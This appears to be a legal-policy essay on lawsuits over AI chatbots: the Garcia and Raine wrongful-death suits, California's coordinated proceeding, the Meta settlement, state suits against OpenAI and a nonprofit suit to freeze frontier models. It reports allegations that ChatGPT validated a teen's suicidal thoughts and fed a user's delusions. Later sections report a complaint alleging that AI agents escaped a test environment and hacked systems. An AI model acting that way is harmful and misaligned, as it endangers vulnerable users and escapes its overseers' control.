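Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, as the Supreme Court had once allowed a beer seller to do for its young male customers. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained how they were alike. Conway also cited a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether any person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to a language model.

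People who usually defend online speech criticized the ruling. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thought Conway was plainly uncomfortable with the question. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that she got it wrong. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory and points out that the First Amendment had defeated similar claims against other media for decades.

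The critics have a good argument that a reader's interest in a text does not depend on who or what wrote it. But winning this point might not have ended the case, because failing to check a child's age is not obviously speech. No higher court reviewed the question, because a federal defendant has no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a suit. Conway's order does not discuss Section 230.

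#### Google's position

Google said it had not made or distributed the app. Garcia alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas had first built the underlying model while working at Google, which had refused on safety grounds to release an earlier chatbot of theirs. She also alleged that Google later supplied computing power that the app could not have existed without. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal to license its model to Google, and Google rehired both founders.

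Conway held that these facts, if proved, could make Google liable both as the maker of a component that it had helped build into a defective product and for knowingly assisting Character Technologies. She distinguished a Supreme Court case about Twitter, which had given the Islamic State the same service it gave everyone, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies.

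Google's presence as a defendant also made a verdict more likely to be paid, because Google could easily afford it. Garcia alleged that the 2024 deal had left only a shell of the start-up. A defendant that cannot pay a judgment, which lawyers call "judgment-proof," has less reason to take care.

#### The settlements

A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. CNN's Clare Duffy reported that the defendants had also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The filings did not disclose the terms, which judges still had to approve, according to the AP. Because Garcia's case ended in a settlement, no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Sewell's death.

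### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), says this was the first wrongful death suit against the company. The Raines allege that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, made him psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

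They also allege that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, their complaint contends that the company used such technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If true, this would help show that a safer design was available. OpenAI could reply that cutting off a person in distress might do harm, unlike refusing to print a song lyric.

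Ryan and colleagues note that the Raines amended their complaint in October 2025, adding allegations of intentional misconduct and asking for punitive damages. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud for such damages. The Raines point to OpenAI's internal guidelines, which they say required ChatGPT to offer crisis resources but also to "assume best intentions" from users.

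OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Adam had told ChatGPT that he had been having suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it, and it had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also blamed Adam's misuse of the product. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reports that it cited terms of use that forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's permission, and anyone to bypass its safeguards or use it to discuss self-harm. OpenAI also invoked Section 230.

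The 100 referrals help both sides, because they show that some safeguards worked but also suggest that the software kept detecting danger while the conversations continued. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not settle causation, because under California law a defendant's conduct need only be a substantial factor in the harm, not the sole one. The misuse defence resembles the cigarette companies' argument that smokers had chosen the risk, but juries may be less willing to accept it when the user was 16, especially if OpenAI knew that many teenagers ignored its terms.

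### The California coordinated proceeding

On 6 November 2025 the organisations that had represented Garcia filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old. Fortune (2025) reported that four of the seven had died by suicide. The others had survived what the Tech Justice Law Project calls delusional disorders, with consequences that included involuntary commitment and debt.

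A week later the lawyers asked for a coordinated proceeding, California's version of multidistrict litigation, in which each plaintiff keeps a separate claim. In their petition they called the litigation a "newly emerging mass tort" and attributed the harm to features of the product: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike displays of empathy, excessive agreement with users, prompts to keep talking, and constant availability. With the harm described this way, the claims remain design claims under the distinction Conway drew in Florida.

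Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists 12 suits from four counties, now grouped as proceeding No. 5431. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13, probably because it includes a case that the lawyers put forward but Murphy left out for lack of proper notice.

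OpenAI supported the grouping, and the Raines opposed it. Coordination spares a defendant from fighting over the same documents in several courts. It was less attractive to the Raines, who had sued first, because Murphy halted every case until a coordination judge took over. The halt also covered arguments over whether the complaints were legally sufficient, the stage at which a judge would normally first decide whether ChatGPT can be a product.

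By late July the number of suits had roughly doubled to about two dozen, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The judge was beginning to plan litigation that could last years. In August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, MLex reported in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). That month, Ryan and colleagues wrote that they expected rulings late in 2026 that could decide chatbot product claims.

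Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October and expected them to join the proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old whose father lives in Lebanon. The plaintiffs in the other two are alive and say that ChatGPT caused their psychosis. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (2026) still treated it as an open question whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

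A ruling that ChatGPT is a product would affect more than these families. Murphy named the state's First Appellate District as the court to review the cases, and that court's published decisions bind trial courts throughout California. The law professor John McGinnis opposes strict liability for AI because of such wider effects. In a passage quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), he argues that courts see the harm but cannot know everything they need to weigh it, and could discourage systems that do more good than harm. California's test lets a jury consider a design's benefits, but the jury will hear at length from a bereaved family and probably very little from people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide.

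### Suits over violence against other people

Some plaintiffs are relatives of people whom a ChatGPT user attacked. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Fortune (2025) reported that her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. The suit is now part of the California proceeding. OpenAI's defence that a user broke its terms fits such a case poorly, because the user is not the plaintiff.

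A federal court will also decide some of these questions, alongside the California judge. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a suit over two deaths, finding that the state cases would not resolve every claim in it, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

Seven federal suits, filed later that month, concern a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The suits, if successful, would create a duty to report users to the police. OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not alert the authorities, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Altman later apologised publicly. California has required psychotherapists since 1976 to protect people whom a patient seriously threatens, and the families want a similar duty for OpenAI, which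 has hundreds of millions of users. Such a rule might prevent some attacks, but it would also give OpenAI a reason to read more private conversations and to report people who were never going to hurt anyone.

The argument for a duty is weaker if the company had no warning. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

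Courts can also act before anyone is hurt, though on a small scale. In April 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man's account locked for several weeks, after a former girlfriend said he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had already suspended the account (Bloomberg Law, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*).

### Product changes after the suits

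Both companies changed their products while the suits were pending, and lawmakers and regulators were acting in the same months.

| Date | Suits and official action | Product changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI's maker and Google | Character.AI announces stricter content limits for minors and a notice after an hour of use |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue over Character.AI | Character.AI announces a separate model for teenagers |
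| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI (26 August) | OpenAI describes planned safeguards for users in crisis (26 August) |
| September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven chatbot companies (11 September); Garcia and Matthew Raine testify in the Senate (16 September) | OpenAI announces age prediction (16 September) and launches parental controls (29 September) |
| October 2025 | California's governor signs SB 243, a law on companion chatbots (13 October) | OpenAI names an expert council on well-being (14 October); Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s (29 October) |
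| November 2025 | Families and survivors file seven more suits against OpenAI (6 November) | Character.AI's ban takes effect (25 November) |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect (1 January); a court filing reveals the Garcia settlement (7 January) | OpenAI begins to introduce age prediction, which estimates whether a user is under 18 (20 January) |

OpenAI came closest to linking its changes to a lawsuit. In a post on the day the Raines sued, the company mentioned recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises but did not name Adam. In its answer to the suit, it cited the parental controls and the expert council as safeguards it had added since his death, according to Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide*. Character.AI attributed its ban on open-ended chat to news reports and questions from regulators.

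A company's failure to mention a lawsuit when it announces a new safeguard is weak evidence that the suit had no effect, because defendants avoid suggesting that a safeguard fixes an earlier fault. California does not let plaintiffs use later safety measures to prove negligence, but its supreme court has held that this rule does not apply to strict liability, the main theory in these cases.

For most of the changes, though, the suits are only one plausible cause. Age prediction came five days after the Federal Trade Commission's demands and on the day of the Senate hearing. California's legislature had also just passed SB 243, which treats known minors differently from adults. Character.AI's age rating had already changed by August 2024, two months before Garcia sued. The best candidate for a direct effect is OpenAI's August post, which the company published within hours of the complaint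 and before the later official actions in the table.

Verdicts against social media companies may add to the pressure on AI companies. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Those verdicts came too late to explain anything in the table.

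### What a confidential settlement can change

The Garcia settlement set no legal precedent. Conway's order does not bind other judges, and it left the questions about speech and causation for later stages of the case, which settled before reaching them. Because the terms are secret, competitors cannot learn from them what a safe chatbot for teenagers would look like or how much an unsafe one costs. The tobacco settlement, by contrast, was public and enforceable in court. If Character.AI promised Garcia any change to its product, the public cannot check whether it keeps the promise.

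Even so, the court's order changed the advice that lawyers give. In Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), the lawyer Lena Kempe calls the ruling a "complete game-changer", which is too strong for a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. She advises developers to test their models for emotionally manipulative answers and keep the results, and suppliers to make their customers cover the cost of any suit over risky uses. Companies that follow this advice will change their testing and contracts without waiting for an appeals court to rule.

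Insurers can respond to a settlement without knowing its terms, because defending a case costs money however it ends. Verisk, which writes standard policy language for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A company whose policy contains one bears more of the risk itself, so it has more reason to prevent harm. These suits may have encouraged insurers to adopt such exclusions, but copyright and defamation claims gave them reasons too. California also forbids insurers to cover punitive damages, so OpenAI itself would have to pay any awarded on the Raines' amended complaint.

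The effect on legislation is easier to trace. Garcia (2025) attached her complaint and the company's motion to dismiss to her Senate testimony, so senators could read the allegations and the free-speech defence together. She also campaigned for SB 243, which a California senator introduced three months after Garcia sued. This fits Engstrom and Rabin's catalyst theory of how lawsuits lead to legislation. The process took far less time than it had with tobacco, and it did not depend on a verdict or secret documents.

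California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a published procedure for responding to suicidal users, and must remind known minors every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. These statutory damages are a modest version of those that made copyright suits worth bringing, and the law also applies to companies that no family has sued.

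## Suits by states and nonprofits to change or halt AI products

The families are mainly suing for damages. State attorneys general sue on behalf of the public, so they can more easily ask a court to order changes to a product for all its users. The closest model for what they might get from an AI company is the settlement that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, reached with most of the states in August 2026.

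### The Meta consent judgment

The states sued Meta in 2023, alleging that it had designed its platforms to encourage compulsive use by children and misled the public about the risks. The claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial on 18 August 2026, and the parties settled in the second week (Clay Calvert, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, 2026). The attorneys general of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories signed the settlement, in which Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered it as a consent judgment on 26 August, giving Meta six months to make the product changes and ten years to pay (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*, 2026).

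Several of the terms become stricter, and the payment larger, if other social media companies accept similar ones:

| Term | At first | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the states | $12 billion | About $17 billion |
| Default daily limit for users under 18 | Two hours | One hour |
| Default overnight block for users under 18 | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

Under the settlement described in the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), only a parent can lift the time limit or the overnight block. Meta must also hide the number of likes from users under 18, silence notifications during school hours, and estimate users' ages. An independent auditor will report regularly on Meta's compliance and can take concerns to the attorneys general.

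Meta's maximum payment is about a twelfth of the commonly quoted total for the tobacco settlement. It is also very little to pay to remove a liability that Meta had warned could be as much as $1.4 trillion. Three states did not join the settlement. Texas settled separately for $1 billion, Florida kept litigating, and New Mexico had already won at trial. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune that the deal did not go as far as what his state had secured alone (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

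### Paying states to regulate a company's rivals

About 29 percent of Meta's maximum payment depends on its competitors. YouTube, TikTok and Snap would have to settle with the states, pay similar penalties and make similar changes, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Daphne Keller (2026) calls this a bounty that a corporation pays state officials for imposing rules on its competitors, and says she has found no precedent for it. By her figures, the 51 attorneys general get an average of $235 million each now and could get $333 million.

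The tobacco settlement came close to being a precedent, because its clause on outside manufacturers also gave the states a financial reason to go after companies that had not signed. But that clause partly compensated the signatories for a competitive disadvantage, since it applied only if they lost market share. Meta's extra payment depends on what its rivals agree to, whether or not Meta loses users to them. The tobacco clause also required a vote by elected legislators, while Meta's requires only that attorneys general decide whom to sue and when to settle. Keller is right that paying a bonus for this is new, although the tobacco companies had a similar aim.

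The argument for covering the whole industry is reasonable. A teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok, and Meta (2026) said that the protections would be truly effective only if TikTok and YouTube adopted them too. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the harm an industry-wide problem and said the states would not be satisfied until they had dealt with all of it. This argument justifies suing the other companies if the evidence supports it, but does not explain why Meta should reward the states for the result.

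TikTok settled with Alabama a month later on terms that Keller considers weak compared with Meta's. Alabama received $116.2 million immediately and will collect another $183.8 million if enough other attorneys general settle with TikTok. This gives Alabama's attorney general a reason to recommend the deal to other states even if its protections are not the best available.

### Terms that a legislature might not be able to impose

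Jeff Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta’s $17 Billion Deal*, describes the settlement as jawboning, meaning government pressure on a company to restrict speech that the government could not restrict directly. His best example is the settlement's ban on showing teenagers the number of likes. In 2025 a federal appeals court provisionally blocked a similar provision in a California law. He also objects to the age checks, because Meta has to collect information about adults to find the minors, which makes anonymous speech harder.

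Bill Pryor had noticed the same feature in the tobacco settlement. But the cigarette companies gave up their own advertising, while the Meta terms also restrict what users can see. Kosseff argues that Meta cannot waive the rights of millions of users, and he doubts that a company facing a potentially ruinous verdict agrees freely. He relies on a 2024 Supreme Court decision about a New York regulator who allegedly pressed insurers and banks to drop the National Rifle Association. The comparison is imperfect because a judge could dismiss a bad claim against Meta, while a regulator's private threat has no such check. But the judge was not deciding the users' rights, and the users took no part in the negotiations.

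Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) that it was unclear whether anyone, including users censored under the settlement's terms, could challenge those terms in court.

The states answer that the terms address the concerns at the core of their suit and protect children now. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children's use of technology, told Jackson that the deal contained many protections her side had sought across the country, including safer default settings and some independent oversight. She would still have preferred the trial to continue, so that the public could hear what Meta knew. A lawyer at the Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented Megan Garcia, said that product changes and transparency mattered more than the money. A New Mexico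 judge has ordered some similar changes after a contested case, which suggests that courts could impose some of the terms without Meta's consent, though appeals may yet show which terms required it.

### State suits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, before refusing to join the Meta settlement, and eight more states sued in October. Like the states that sued Meta, they accuse the company of deception. A state has to show that a company misled consumers, but it usually doesn't have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of the families' cases.

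Consumer protection statutes typically let an attorney general ask for civil penalties and an order to stop the illegal practice. Florida's allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and Iowa's up to $40,000 for each violation. If a Florida court counted a million misled users as a million wilful violations, the maximum would be $10 billion. A court would be unlikely to award that much, but the possibility gives the states leverage in settlement talks.

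Deception claims are less useful for changing how a model works. The obvious remedy for a false safety claim is to stop making it, which a company could do by rewriting its advertisements. To get the equivalent of Meta's time limits, the states would probably need a settlement or a separate finding that the design was unfair. A clause about rivals would also be harder to write for chatbots. There are only a few large social media platforms, but anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement.

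Iowa's suit goes further by including a count about the testing of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. An agent that escapes from a test could endanger people who have never used ChatGPT or seen an advertisement for it. To rule on this claim, a court would have to decide how securely a developer must contain a system before releasing it. Such a rule would govern research, and it would resemble a safety regulation much more than a rule about honest marketing does.

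### The nonprofits' suit to halt new models

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits asked the San Francisco Superior Court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new advanced models. Ngugi (2026), in *Four Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, and SpaceXAI*, writes that the nonprofits aim to freeze AI capabilities at current levels. Their lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, joined the states' case against Meta when he was New Jersey's attorney general.

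*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, by Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI, begins by alleging that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI took days to notice. It also alleges other incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and unauthorised access to an Australian government health database. It then quotes leaders of the AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

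California's Unfair Competition Law forbids any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. A practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, so private plaintiffs can use the statute to enforce laws that only officials might otherwise enforce. A practice can also be unfair without being illegal, and some California courts judge unfairness by weighing the practice's harm against its usefulness. Private plaintiffs cannot recover damages under the statute, but they can ask for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something.

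According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint challenges five practices as unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. None of the companies had answered in court by 13 November. The nonprofits will have to identify laws that these practices break or persuade a judge that the practices are unfair. That should be easier for hacking than for research into a system nobody has built yet.

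#### Standing

In 2004, California voters limited private suits under this law to plaintiffs who lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The nonprofits can rely on their own losses, even if no AI system has injured any of their members. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's supreme court let an organisation sue because it had diverted staff time to counter an insurer's policy. Money spent on the lawsuit itself does not count. A group that had to change its ordinary work because of these companies' models could therefore plausibly sue, but it must show that the expense resulted from each defendant's conduct and not just from general alarm about AI.

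#### Proof of future harm

A judge can issue an injunction before any harm has happened, but the plaintiff must show a real threat. The executives' statements help, since a company cannot easily dismiss its own chief executive's warnings as uninformed, but they are poor evidence for this order. Amodei's figure concerns AI in general, not Anthropic's next model, and it does not show how much the risk would fall if five American companies stopped while developers elsewhere continued.

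The alleged escapes are more specific and have already happened, but they support a narrower remedy. If the danger is that agents break out during tests, a judge could order better containment and prompt reporting. To justify a complete halt, the nonprofits must show that no such measure would work. They argue that the companies do not understand their own systems well enough to control them, but expert witnesses would have to persuade the court that this is true of every model the order covers.

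#### Judicial competence

California courts can refuse an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if granting it would require them to make complex economic policy or take over an agency's work. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court refused on this ground to supervise nursing home staffing levels. Halting the most advanced AI research in the country would be a much larger intervention.

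The order would also be hard to write. An injunction has to be clear enough that a company knows when it is in contempt. "Current levels" of capability could mean scores on a set of tests, the computing power used in training, or the tasks a model can complete. A company might also improve an existing model by giving it better tools, without training a new one. The Meta judgment avoided most of these problems because its terms, such as two hours a day, are easy to measure.

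#### The opposing antitrust suit

The companies also face an antitrust suit over their support for slowing development. Federal antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a joint pause could look like such an agreement. But the law generally protects companies that ask the government to impose the restriction, even if they would profit from it.

This makes a settlement with the nonprofits harder. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that the cigarette companies were immune from an antitrust challenge to the tobacco settlement because they had settled with state governments. Four private organisations could not offer the same protection so easily. If five competitors promised the nonprofits that they would stop building better models, another plaintiff might challenge the agreement as a cartel. A judge's order after a contested trial would be safer for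 the companies, because they would not have agreed to it.

### Liability for harm too large to pay for

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell gives four factors for choosing between lawsuits after an accident and rules that apply beforehand. Liability works better when companies know more than regulators about the risks and the cost of avoiding them. It also tends to be cheaper to run, because courts act only after someone is hurt. Regulation works better when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause, or could escape being sued.

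AI developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. That advantage is smaller if the nonprofits are right that developers do not understand the models either. Developers could well escape suit for some harms, because investigators may never establish which model helped a criminal plan a cyberattack, and an extreme catastrophe could leave no working court to hear a claim.

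The inability to pay matters most. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets and its new model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is $100 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on removing the risk, although doing so would prevent ten times that much expected harm. The developer is judgment-proof against most of the harm, despite being one of the richest companies in the world.

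Insurance ordinarily discourages dangerous conduct, because insurers have to pay for accidents and so charge riskier customers more. But the nonprofits' complaint quotes a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. If so, mandatory insurance for developers would cover smaller disasters but not the largest ones.

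An injunction does not depend on the defendant's wealth, so the nonprofits' suit avoids this problem. But it gives up the main advantage of liability, which is that a court awarding damages after an accident can leave the choice of precautions to the developer. A judge who decides in advance what the developer may build needs the knowledge that Shavell expected regulators to lack. The judge would also have fewer technical staff than an agency, and only the evidence that the parties chose to present.

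### Punitive damages for uninsurable risk

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way to keep liability useful. A developer whose system causes a smaller accident would pay for that harm, plus punitive damages for the uninsurable catastrophe its conduct had risked. The punitive award would be larger if the precautions that could have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. Courts could award these damages without finding malice or recklessness.

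In the example above, the developer could not pay $9.9 billion of the expected harm. If its system was likely to cause ten smaller accidents of the relevant kind, an extra $990 million in damages for each would make the developer bear the whole expected cost while it was still solvent. The $1 billion precaution would then be well worth the money to the developer. Weil's proposal is a good answer to the judgment-proof problem in principle, because it charges the company for taking the risk, before a catastrophe occurs.

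This approach depends on smaller accidents happening first, though. If the first serious accident is the catastrophe, courts will have had no earlier case in which to award the money. The incidents the nonprofits describe suggest that smaller failures do occur, but some, such as a false tip to the police, may cause little damage that anyone can sue over. Juries would also have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and their estimates could differ enormously.

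Existing doctrine is another obstacle to Weil's proposal. The US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and in 2007 it overturned an award against Philip Morris because a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case. Charging a developer for hypothetical deaths would go further than the award in either case. The proposal would probably need legislation, and perhaps a change in the Court's view of what due process allows.

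### Federal limits and new federal liability

Much of this litigation rests on state law, which Congress can override. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a legislative proposal to replace them with a national standard. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute on its own. The order targeted laws written for AI, whereas the attorneys general are suing under consumer protection laws that apply to every business.

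If Congress enacted it, the White House framework of March 2026 would go further, stopping states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct with their models. It would leave general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety in place, so the states' deception claims against OpenAI would probably survive. The suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting would be more at risk because a user committed the crime. An order under California law to stop developing new models would also be more at risk. Much would depend on whether Congress treated a private suit as a form of state regulation.

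The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would expand liability instead. It would classify AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. States could keep stronger protections. The bill would settle by statute whether AI systems are products, a question the California families have been waiting for a judge to decide, but it would not address harm too large for any developer to pay for. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.
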